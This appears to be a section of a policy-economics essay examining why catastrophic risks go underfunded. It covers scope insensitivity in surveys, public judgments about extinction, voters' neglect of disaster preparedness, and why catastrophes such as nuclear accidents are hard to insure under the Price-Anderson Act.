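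### What other surveys found

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, conceded that surveys can show insensitivity to scope but denied that this is the general rule. Of the 22 studies he reviewed that had tested for sensitivity to scope, four found none and two had mixed results. In the other 16, people were willing to pay more for a larger amount of the good. Two of the largest studies used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, and both strongly rejected insensitivity. Critics of the bird survey and others like it argued that the questions had defined the goods poorly.

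Carson's count shows that people do not always ignore scope, but it is weaker evidence on whether they respond enough. If people would pay 20 percent more to prevent a harm a hundred times as large, a big enough survey would detect the difference and pass the test, yet the value placed on each victim would have fallen by a factor of 83. The NOAA panel had asked for "adequate" responsiveness, and economists still disagree about how to measure that. Desvousges and two coauthors proposed criteria for adequacy and found that almost no earlier study supplied enough data to apply them. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) was a reply to their article.

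Later research suggests that sensitivity to scope depends heavily on whether people can compare options. In a 2010 foreword to the bird study, Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote it, pointed out that each shopper had seen only one number, whereas customers in a market see the alternatives side by side. Surveys that let people choose among several levels of harm find more sensitivity to scope, but they may also exaggerate what people would really pay. Such exaggeration is common in any case. A review Boyle cites compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies and found a median overstatement of 35 percent.

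Voters usually hear about one disaster at a time, like the respondents in the bird survey. An official who compares several programs in one budget is more like the shopper in a market, and so may respond better to scale.

### Valuing human lives

The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that people are more sensitive to numbers when the victims are human. He uses the term "psychic numbing" for the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims. In an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1997, participants said how many lives a $10 million medical research grant would have to save to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The required number apparently rose because participants were judging by the share of victims saved.

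In a small brain-imaging study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), 25 participants said how much they would hypothetically spend, up to £100,000, to save groups of different sizes. For people in their home country, the average offer per person fell from £13,175 for one person to £2,972 for five and £721 for 32. The total offered for 32 people was about £23,000, less than twice the amount for one. The average fell to about £7 per person in groups of more than 10,000, but the £100,000 limit would have kept it below £10 anyway. The limit does not explain the decline in the smaller groups, because only two or three participants reached it.

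These participants passed the weak test, since they paid more to save more people, and failed the strong one by a wide margin.

### Judgments about human extinction

Studies of how people judge human extinction, the largest possible harm, do not simply add to the evidence of scope insensitivity. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had devised a similar comparison. He thought that going from near-extinction to extinction was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction, because it would also destroy humanity's future, and he expected most people to disagree.

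He was right about most people. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent in a British sample and 19 percent in an American one thought the second step was worse than the first. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so a person who counts only the living should consider it worse. The majority were responding to the number of deaths and giving little weight to future generations.

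The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50 percent in Britain and 39 percent in the United States when the question mentioned that humanity might otherwise have a long future. It rose to 77 and 67 percent when the question described that future as a utopia. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on immediate suffering and overlook long-term consequences unless someone points them out.

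In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 percent for this century. The median in a previous survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk was 6 percent. The typical respondent was therefore not dismissing a small probability. But answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Only 3 percent of participants in an earlier study gave a date within 100 years when asked when humanity would go extinct.

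The median American respondent said extinction would have to be 30 percent likely before preventing it became society's top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 percent. In a separate survey, Americans ranked extinction sixth among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues tested whether better reasoning would change the ranking. In one experiment, half of 1,000 participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people, an exercise meant to highlight how much larger the stakes of extinction are. The median probability of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they gave it no more priority over other issues than before. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities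 by consequences. This also did not raise the priority they gave to extinction, and it lowered their median estimate of its probability from 12 to 5 percent.

If poor arithmetic caused the low ranking, the training should have helped. Participants may not have known how to apply it to extinction, or may care more about present suffering. Some may doubt that anyone can find measures that work. Two-thirds of participants in the training study agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but they could still think that extra money would achieve little. A person who doubts a measure's effect is applying the marginal test, correctly or not, and isn't making an error about scope.

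### When people exaggerate small probabilities

Whether people ignore or exaggerate a small probability depends on the hazard. Zeckhauser reports that many Americans fail to buy flood insurance even at subsidized prices, while others buy it just after a disaster and soon let it lapse. Slovic found that people worry more about dreaded or unfamiliar hazards than about everyday ones that kill more people.

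The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for an overreaction in which strong emotion makes people think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18, which follow the odds much more closely.

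Emotion similarly seems to make people less sensitive to quantity. *Frozen by stress* summarizes work by Hsee and Rottenstreich, who found that people would donate about the same amount to save one panda or four when the presentation was emotionally rich.

Public reactions to asbestos followed the same pattern. The danger varies more than a thousandfold between types of asbestos and between groups of exposed people. Zeckhauser notes that parents' demands led schools short of money to spend heavily on removing asbestos that posed little risk.

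Some apparent overreactions are defensible. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. Fischhoff pointed out that a reasonable person could have believed at the time that the old aviation statistics no longer applied. A new technology has no record of past accidents, so it is similarly hard to say whether a frightened public is exaggerating the risk or responding sensibly to uncertainty.

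People also tend to overvalue the complete removal of a risk. Zeckhauser imagines a homeowner with a 0.3 percent chance of losing her house to a flood and a 0.7 percent chance of losing it to a hurricane. One option eliminates the flood risk, leaving a total risk of 0.7 percent. Another cuts both risks by 40 percent, leaving 0.6 percent. The second option is safer, but he suspects many people would choose the first. In a real case, AIDS activists supported ending trials of a vaccine that offered perhaps 40 percent protection, preferring to wait for a better one.

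This tendency works against most precautions for catastrophic technology risks, because they only make a disaster somewhat less likely. Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by about a twentieth. A program that promised to eliminate a much smaller danger might well win support more easily.

Engineered pandemics and similar threats are easy to ignore because nobody has lived through one, but they also attract attention because they are dreadful, unfamiliar and easy to dramatize.

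### From individual judgments to public budgets

Matthew Warren, reporting Schubert and his colleagues' findings for the British Psychological Society, wrote that cognitive biases could partly explain why society does too little to prevent extinction. However, the experiments did not examine budgets. Attributing low public spending to bias requires evidence that individuals misjudge the risks, that budgets follow public opinion, and that experts do not correct the error.

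Evidence that individuals misjudge scale is fairly strong. Most surveys find that people would pay more to prevent greater harm, but sometimes only slightly more. If a household would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, it may be offering too much for the small number or too little for the large one. Scope insensitivity therefore predicts that a society will neglect its largest risks relative to smaller ones, but not that it will spend too little overall.

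Budgets sometimes follow public opinion, as the asbestos removal shows. Zeckhauser also thought that in 1994 the murder of one priest in Haiti had influenced US foreign policy more than the massacre of hundreds of thousands of people in Rwanda. This looks like scope insensitivity by a government, though it may also be because Haiti is much closer to the United States and its instability affected American interests more directly.

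Spending on extinction risks falls far short of what people say they want. The median respondent in Coleman and colleagues' American survey wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on reducing these risks, or more than $10 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the spending they favor, and the same people might vote against the taxes. They might also see no need to press for more, because the median respondent believed the world was already spending 2 percent of its income, or about $2 trillion a year. That mistaken belief could hold down spending even if people valued prevention correctly. How voters reward officials for spending on disasters is better evidence of what they want than a survey answer.

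Experts could correct the public's insensitivity to scale fairly easily, because an agency that multiplies expected deaths by a constant value of a statistical life counts the millionth death as much as the first. This works only if the analysis affects the budget, and Stone's doubts about whether regulators follow such analyses apply here too. Coleman and colleagues note that many experts would make preventing extinction a top priority at probabilities far below the public's threshold of 20 to 40 percent.

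Institutions can also make individual errors worse. Viscusi found that workers exposed to asbestos demanded extra pay roughly in line with the danger, and that this pay implied values of life similar to those in other studies. Yet policymakers rarely distinguished between levels of exposure that differed by a factor of a thousand. In this case, the workers judged the risk better than policymakers did. Zeckhauser concluded that collective decisions may worsen people's difficulties with probability.

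Fischhoff was uneasy about how Posner used psychology to explain neglect. Posner's conclusions often differed from Fischhoff's own reading of the research, and the book seemed to give strong and weak studies equal weight. Fischhoff also asked how anyone could know that society was doing too little about some risks and too much about others when nobody knew how large the risks were.

That objection is weaker for risks with known probabilities, such as asteroids. By Posner's figures, NASA was spending about $670 for each expected death from a 2-kilometer asteroid, although he valued each life at $2 million. The gap could exist because the public barely responds to the number of victims, but also because countries free ride on each other or because politicians expect to leave office before an impact.

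## Short political horizons

In a Project Syndicate article, Posner's first reason for neglect was that politicians with limited terms tend to discount disasters that will probably strike after they leave office. A disaster that happens once a century on average has a 3.9 percent chance of happening within a four-year term and a 63 percent chance within a century. About 96 of every 100 politicians who skip precautions against such a disaster will therefore finish a four-year term without it happening.

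But a short term also limits how long a politician must fund the precaution. Whether she has a reason to neglect the risk depends on when the costs and benefits arrive and who notices them.

### When a short term creates a bias

Suppose the tsunami warning system from the earlier illustration, which was worth $50 million a year in lives saved, costs $30 million a year to run. Over a four-year term, it costs $120 million and prevents $200 million of expected loss. Over fifty years, it costs $1.5 billion and prevents $2.5 billion. A politician who counted only the costs and benefits during her term would still run the system. A tsunami is unlikely during her term, but she also pays for only four years of protection.

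The answer changes if the cost comes before the benefits. Suppose a sea wall costs $600 million to build and prevents the same $50 million of expected loss each year for fifty years. The table leaves out discounting, apart from the interest on the loan.

| Precaution | Cost in a four-year term | Loss prevented in the term | Cost over 50 years | Loss prevented over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
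| Warning system | $120 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Sea wall, paid for at once | $600 million | $200 million | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Sea wall, paid for with a 50-year loan at 3 percent | $93 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

The wall is the better investment, but a politician who has to pay for it at once loses $400 million by the end of her term. She would need to stay in office for twelve years to break even. Borrowing removes the bias, because the loan spreads the cost over the same years as the benefit. The bias returns if the wall takes four years to build, since she would then make payments for her whole term and leave as the protection began.

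Posner's argument therefore applies to some precautions much better than others. Mapping asteroids is like the wall, because the money is spent before the map is complete and the warning might be useful decades later. Inspecting laboratories is like the sirens, because an inspection this year mostly prevents accidents this year.

Even a precaution whose costs and benefits are spread evenly over time can lose votes if people notice more of the cost than the benefit. Suppose voters notice all of the $30 million spent each year on the warning system but credit the government with only half of the $50 million in damage it prevents. The system then seems to lose $5 million a year, and a politician who follows voters' judgment will scrap it. Short terms don't cause this bias, since a leader who served for twenty years would have the same reason to scrap the system if voters still gave only half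 credit.

### Healy and Malhotra's study

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward governments for protecting them. For about 3,100 counties, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion a year in damage to property and crops.

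They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings between elections. Where relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. They estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, though the margin of error allows for an effect up to about a sixth as strong as that of relief.

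Yet preparedness spending did reduce disaster damage. A 1 percent increase over the previous two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1 percent increase, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage, roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimate the full return at about $15 per dollar, counting later years and allowing for interest and for wear on levees and equipment.

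This is the kind of elasticity that Parson found missing from Posner's method. It is small, but it is larger than the ratio of the budget to the damage, about 1.4 percent, so the next dollar easily passed the marginal test. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with returns from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar within one cycle. It leaves out lives saved, which would raise the return. It also measures the average project, and Healy and Malhotra expected the best project the government had not yet funded to return somewhat less.

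The study's own tests give little support to the idea that short horizons cause underfunding, though it is often cited as proof of it. About 45 percent of preparedness spending went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters didn't reward those either. Relief in the year before an election earned about as many votes as relief over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting the earlier money. Larger preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, did no better with voters than small ones.

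Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals and ignored relief that paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending paid for shared benefits, and the 0.4 percent that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would have rewarded private protection. Politicians may therefore underfund preparedness as much because its benefits are shared as because they come later.

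### Whether voters want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that election results cannot show what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When asked whether prevention or relief should come first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. More respondents still chose prevention than relief after reading arguments for both sides.

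Survey answers are weak evidence of what voters will support, as the research on willingness to pay showed, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. These votes are better evidence, although officials may put only the more popular projects on the ballot.

Earlier work found similar but weaker support for preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, which received only about 3 percent of federal spending on the two between 1985 and 2010. People who had lived through a disaster did not allocate more to preparedness than others. Respondents who read that preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion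 allocated only about $5 million more on average.

Bechtel and Mannino also measured patience and found that the most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. Impatience among voters is real, but it can't explain a gap between 48 percent and 3 percent.

Both sides could be right if voters want prevention but do not know who provides it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what hypothetical governors had spent, and a ballot measure describes the project to voters, but few voters in a presidential election know whether the federal government has paid for a flood map. As a result, officials may misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicize their prevention work.

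Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) proposed that people value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but expect less from it, and designed an experiment in rural Malawi to test this. The modest response to the Katrina figures suggests that such doubts are a small part of the explanation in the United States.

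Studies of real elections since 2009 have had mixed results. In France, *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) found that prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans. In California, the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that the policy brought incumbents no extra support on average, and modest gains only where residents had previously suffered little insurance disruption. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a Mexico City program that helped households withstand water shortages. Because the program helped particular households, this result fits the American finding that voters reward benefits they receive themselves.

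### Credit for a disaster that did not happen

The benefits of disaster prevention are harder to see than those of relief, because they consist of damage that never happened. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and officials on preparing for disasters. People credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001. The Bush administration canceled the program on the day of the earthquake.

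Project Impact may also be evidence that governments can earn credit by making prevention visible. Relative to 1996, the Democrats did about 1.9 points better in 2000 in counties with the program than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

Even a successful precaution can look like waste. In the model from *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), an incumbent loses office if disaster strikes, but voters may also punish her for precautions they later judge unnecessary. If a precaution halved the 3.9 percent chance of disaster during her term, it would raise her chance of re-election by at most 2 percentage points. If the charge of wasting money would lower that chance by more, she is better off doing nothing.

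Voters can do no more than remove a leader from office, whether a flood kills a thousand people or a million. Like judgment-proof firms, politicians therefore have an incentive to prevent disasters that stops growing just as a disaster becomes catastrophic.

In the same model, policy serves voters better when they judge leaders on what has already happened than when they try to predict how leaders will perform. A competent leader who faces forward-looking voters ignores what she privately knows. Getting voters to think harder is therefore not an obvious remedy.

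A disaster shortly before an election may even help an incumbent. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) found that mayors gained votes after a disaster close to the election, but not after one six or nine months before it. Other research has found that gratitude for a well-handled disaster can last for several elections, so voters' memories are not always this short.

### The threshold of attention

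Posner's second political reason is officials' "high threshold of attention," which does not depend on their terms of office, since even a minister who served for life would have too many risks to consider. According to *Getting around to disaster prevention*, in Maclean's, Posner thought that addressing every possible disaster would bankrupt the world many times over, so some threshold is sensible.

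The harm comes from setting the threshold by probability. Suppose an official ignores anything with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. She will consider a hazard that reliably kills 100 people every year but ignore a 2-kilometer asteroid impact, which has annual odds of 1 in 250,000. If the impact would kill 1.5 billion people, those odds give an average of 6,000 deaths a year. A threshold based on expected loss would reverse her choice, but someone would have to estimate the loss before she saw the risk, and for a new technology there may be no estimate.

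### Spending after a disaster

People usually expect a disaster to correct the neglect. In January 2005 experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb," and little happened. After Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not protect, 67 percent voted in favor. The bonds also spread the cost over time, as the loan for the sea wall does.

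Public interest in disaster protection can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, and some of the drop may be reasonable, since repairs had begun. The delays after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 are harder to justify. The federal government started a program to strengthen the New Orleans levees by 1978, then moved the completion date to 1991 and later to 2008. The work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

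Most disasters don't start such a cycle. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending did not rise significantly in counties that had suffered more damage, but relief spending did. FEMA officials told them that critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help the victims, which pushed the agency toward relief. Relief spending per person rose from $5 in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Spending per person on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.41 to $0.53, partly because the government had shifted its focus to terrorism.

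Galanis and colleagues (2026) argue that disasters can strengthen people's beliefs about climate change and still reduce the amount of climate policy that follows.

A cycle of this kind favors different precautions than a short term in office does. A burst of money after a disaster suits projects with a large initial cost, such as a levee that lasts for decades. It suits inspections, stockpiles and monitoring badly, because they need money every year, including years when the disaster has been forgotten. The burst may also be too large. Healy and Malhotra suggest that spending on airline security after the attacks of September 2001 was perhaps excessive, and they link it to the same voters who neglect levees.

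The cycle also depends on a disaster that people survive and learn from. If a technology has never caused a catastrophe, voters have nothing to react to, and if a catastrophe ended civilization, no one would be left to increase funding.

### Parties, agencies and long-serving rulers

Politicians do not decide alone. A party expects to compete in elections long after its current leader retires, so it has a reason to protect its reputation. Civil servants and judges often stay in their jobs for decades. If parties, the civil service and the courts planned ahead, a president's four-year term would matter much less.

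The American data offer some evidence on parties, because Healy and Malhotra measured the vote for the president's party rather than for the president personally. They found no sign that preparedness spending in one election cycle earned votes in the next, including in counties that disasters then hit. The test is imperfect because the presidency may have changed parties in between, but it doesn't support the idea that voters reward parties for preparedness when they don't reward individual politicians.

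Courts have long horizons but seldom choose budgets, and they mostly hear from people who have already been harmed. Civil services are more promising. In New Orleans, the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the annual probability of the flood in advance. But it could not finish the levees without money from elected politicians, each of whom could postpone the work with little harm to himself. FEMA's changes of direction show the same dependence on politicians.

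Still, the objection weakens any claim that democracies cannot plan. The levee program lasted for decades, although progress was slow, and California's voters paid for flood control that most of them would never use. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short tells officials that voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and is explained to them. Recent cuts to federal disaster funding have left more of these decisions to states and cities. Those governments are closer to the people a levee protects, but their leaders also face elections.

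A ruler who expects to stay in power for twenty years has an 18 percent chance of facing a once-a-century disaster and would see the sea wall repay its cost. But he may have less to fear from the disaster if nobody can vote him out. Research that Healy and Malhotra cite found that politicians in India responded more actively to crises where the news media were more active. This suggests that public scrutiny matters as well as time in office, though the research covered the response to crises, not their prevention. Neither the American voting data nor the surveys compare leaders with different tenures, so they can't show whether longer terms would raise spending on prevention.

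Appointed agencies do not face elections, and in principle they could combine expertise with a long horizon. But to plan over decades, an agency needs secure funding as well as secure staff. An independent regulator funded by fees from the firms it inspects would meet that condition better than FEMA did, but it could become dependent on those firms.

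## Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurance could encourage some of the safety work that politicians and agencies neglect, because an insurer has its own money at stake for as long as it covers a risk. It charges a premium every year, even without a disaster, and customers can often lower the premium by taking precautions. If no insurer will cover a risk, the firm that creates it loses this yearly incentive to spend on safety.

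### How premiums pay for precautions

Suppose a warehouse has a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 million fire. If an insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $100,000 a year. Sprinklers that halve the chance of a fire would cut the premium to $50,000, so the owner gains by installing them if they cost less than $50,000 a year. In making this comparison, a private company applies the marginal test for underfunding. Zeckhauser notes that in theory brick buildings should cost less to insure than wooden ones, and buildings with sprinklers less than those without.

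Real premiums reflect risk only crudely. Zeckhauser's house had 80-year-old wiring of a type that experts disagreed about. His insurer presumably had reliable information on the danger but ignored it in setting his rate.

Liability insurance, which pays for harm that the policyholder causes to others, is the important kind of cover for technology risks. Insurance on a firm's own property would give it little reason to protect its neighbors. For example, an insurer that covered a whole neighborhood would charge extra for a house likely to set fire to the others, but a competitor that insured only that house could charge less because it wouldn't pay for damage to the rest.

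### What makes a risk insurable

A risk is easiest to insure when losses strike customers independently, insurers can estimate the probability, and the worst loss is small compared with their capital, the money they hold to pay claims that exceed premiums. Insurers also need to know how careful their customers are. Catastrophic risks usually meet none of these conditions.

The independence of claims matters even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It pays $10 million a year on average whether the claims are independent or all come at once. The table compares the two cases, assuming investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting their capital at risk.

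| | Independent claims | All claims at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | $21 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per policy, including the cost of capital | $10,550 | $59,500 |

An insurer might cover 1,000 customers who each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will very rarely face more than 21 claims in a year. But if one event would hit every customer, there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer must pay all 1,000 of them, so it needs $990 million on top of the $10 million that covers average claims. Holding that reserve would raise each customer's premium to almost six times the expected loss. Selling more policies makes independent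 claims more predictable, but it doesn't help when the claims come together.

Even a weak correlation between claims greatly increases the standard deviation of total claims. A correlation of 0.01 between any two claims raises it from $3.1 million to $10.4 million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about $32 million. Claims from businesses that rely on the same AI model are correlated because one flaw could cause losses for all of them in the same week.

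Zeckhauser distinguishes diversifiable risks, which are large for the victims but small relative to the economy, from generic risks, which are so large that they affect everyone even after being shared. A $1 billion loss is a disaster for 100,000 people who lose $10,000 each, but shared among all Americans, it came to only about $4 per person when he wrote. Nuclear war is a generic risk, so no unaffected group would be left to pay the victims.

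An insurer also needs to estimate the probability of a disaster to set a price. Fifty years without an accident are 60 percent likely if the annual chance is 1 in 100 and 95 percent likely if it is 1 in 1,000. A clean record therefore does little to help an insurer tell these risks apart, though the premium for one should be ten times the premium for the other. Small accidents are a poor guide too. Zeckhauser saw no reason to assume that once-a-century disasters are proportional to accidents that happen dozens of times a year, or that the same measures prevent both.

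Courts and legislatures can change the size of a loss after the insurer has sold the policy. Zeckhauser thought that Lloyd's of London, an insurance market known for covering unusual risks, nearly collapsed partly because it failed to anticipate a surge in lawsuits. Insurers can cap what they pay, but a cap removes the protection against extreme losses that customers most need. If the losses have a fat tail, much of the expected loss may lie above any cap an insurer could afford.

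Human extinction cannot be insured against, because no one would be left to pay or receive a claim. Customers so have no reason to buy a policy, and an insurer could sell one at any price without ever having to pay out. A laboratory's premium would therefore include nothing for the risk of extinction, even if its insurer knew the exact probability.

### When the firm cannot pay

Insurance can also fail because a judgment-proof firm may not want it. A firm with $10 billion in assets that could cause $1 trillion in harm would bear at most 1 percent of that harm. In the earlier model of safety spending, any firm with $200 billion or less to lose spent nothing, so the threat of losing $10 billion would not lead this firm to spend on safety.

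*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that because a firm cannot pay damages beyond its assets, it may build something it should not, and it may take too little care once it has built it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it fails a test of care such as the Hand rule. Suppose a precaution would halve a 1 percent annual chance of the $1 trillion disaster, which is worth $5 billion a year to society. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm only $50 million a year, half of 1 percent of its $10 billion. Under negligence, it saves $100 million, because a careful firm owes nothing even if the disaster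 happens. That is still far short of $5 billion, and it requires courts to know what adequate care is for a technology that may be only a few years old.

The same limit weakens the demand for insurance. If the annual chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 1 in 10,000, full cover would cost at least $100 million a year, while the firm's own expected loss is only $1 million. The other $99 million would insure harm the firm would never have to pay for. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit never buys cover for more than it could pay itself, and a cautious firm does so only if its assets exceed a certain level.

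Larger penalties can make matters worse by driving dangerous work to firms with less to lose. After the Exxon Valdez spill, there was clear evidence that damages had been set in relation to Exxon's annual profits, and Zeckhauser expected that small companies might start shipping oil for the large ones.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the main precedent for a technology that private insurers would not fully cover. According to National Geographic, insurers in the 1950s were unwilling to take on its unfamiliar risks. Electric utilities would not go ahead without protection. If the firms involved have enough to lose, an uninsurable risk can therefore discourage dangerous activity as well as reduce safety.

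Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the liability of nuclear plant owners. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the law was meant to make sure there was money for victims and to remove the threat of huge claims that kept private companies out of the industry. Congress meant the protection to last ten years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065.

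The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the United States covers damage from nuclear accidents. Owners must carry $500 million in private insurance for each plant site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15.0 billion, bringing the total to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion if a 5 percent surcharge applies. Above that limit the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay more. In return, owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

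The pool relies on many reactor owners who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. It collects most of the money only after an accident, so nobody has to hold $15 billion in reserve. But an owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full sum takes more than six years. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, points out that payments spread over years are worth less than the same sum paid at once, and that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

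No American nuclear accident has yet needed the shared pool. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million of the $140 million they had available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers were already paying living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave.

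The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan would have overwhelmed the American liability system. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors that released radiation would count separately. Earth Track, which includes the cost of cleanup, puts the total at more than fifteen times the American pool.

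The Act is better at compensating victims than at encouraging reactor owners to be careful. If a company's only reactor has an accident that causes $15.5 billion in damage, the company pays $158 million into the pool, about 1 percent of the total and the same amount it would pay for an accident at another company's plant. It would also lose its reactor and its reputation. Those losses are strong reasons to be careful, but they stay about the same whether the radiation does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage to the surrounding area.

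### How large the hidden subsidy is

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because owners avoid paying for insurance against the largest accidents. The subsidy is worth the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the cover the law requires.

The Price-Anderson Act subsidizes nuclear reactor owners by limiting their liability for accidents. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated this subsidy by extrapolating from the premiums that owners paid. Their highest figure was $33 million a year per reactor in 2001 dollars, or about $3.4 billion a year for the 103 reactors then covered. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

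Anthony Heyes then doubted his own correction, writing in a Cato Institute article (2002) that both estimates were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that the insurer knows the true chances of accidents of every size and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought that insurers didn't know these chances and were as ignorant of them as economists.

Known premiums are a poor guide to the cost of insuring larger accidents. In 2025 the average premium for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year. Even if this equals the expected claims and every accident causes at least $10 million in damage, the cost of extending the cover to $100 billion depends on how quickly larger accidents become rarer.

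| Each tenfold increase in damage makes an accident | Fair premium for cover between $500 million and $100 billion |
|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | $11,000 a year |
| 10 times rarer | $1.2 million a year |
| About 3 times rarer | $15.6 million a year |

All three rows fit the same $1.1 million premium, although the last subsidy is about 1,400 times the first.

Heyes's article also puts the corrected subsidy at perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which cannot be right if the annual figures are correct. A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a $3 million subsidy would be about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. After Congress renewed the Act in 2005, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy using studies by the NRC and the Department of Energy and concluded that it was small.

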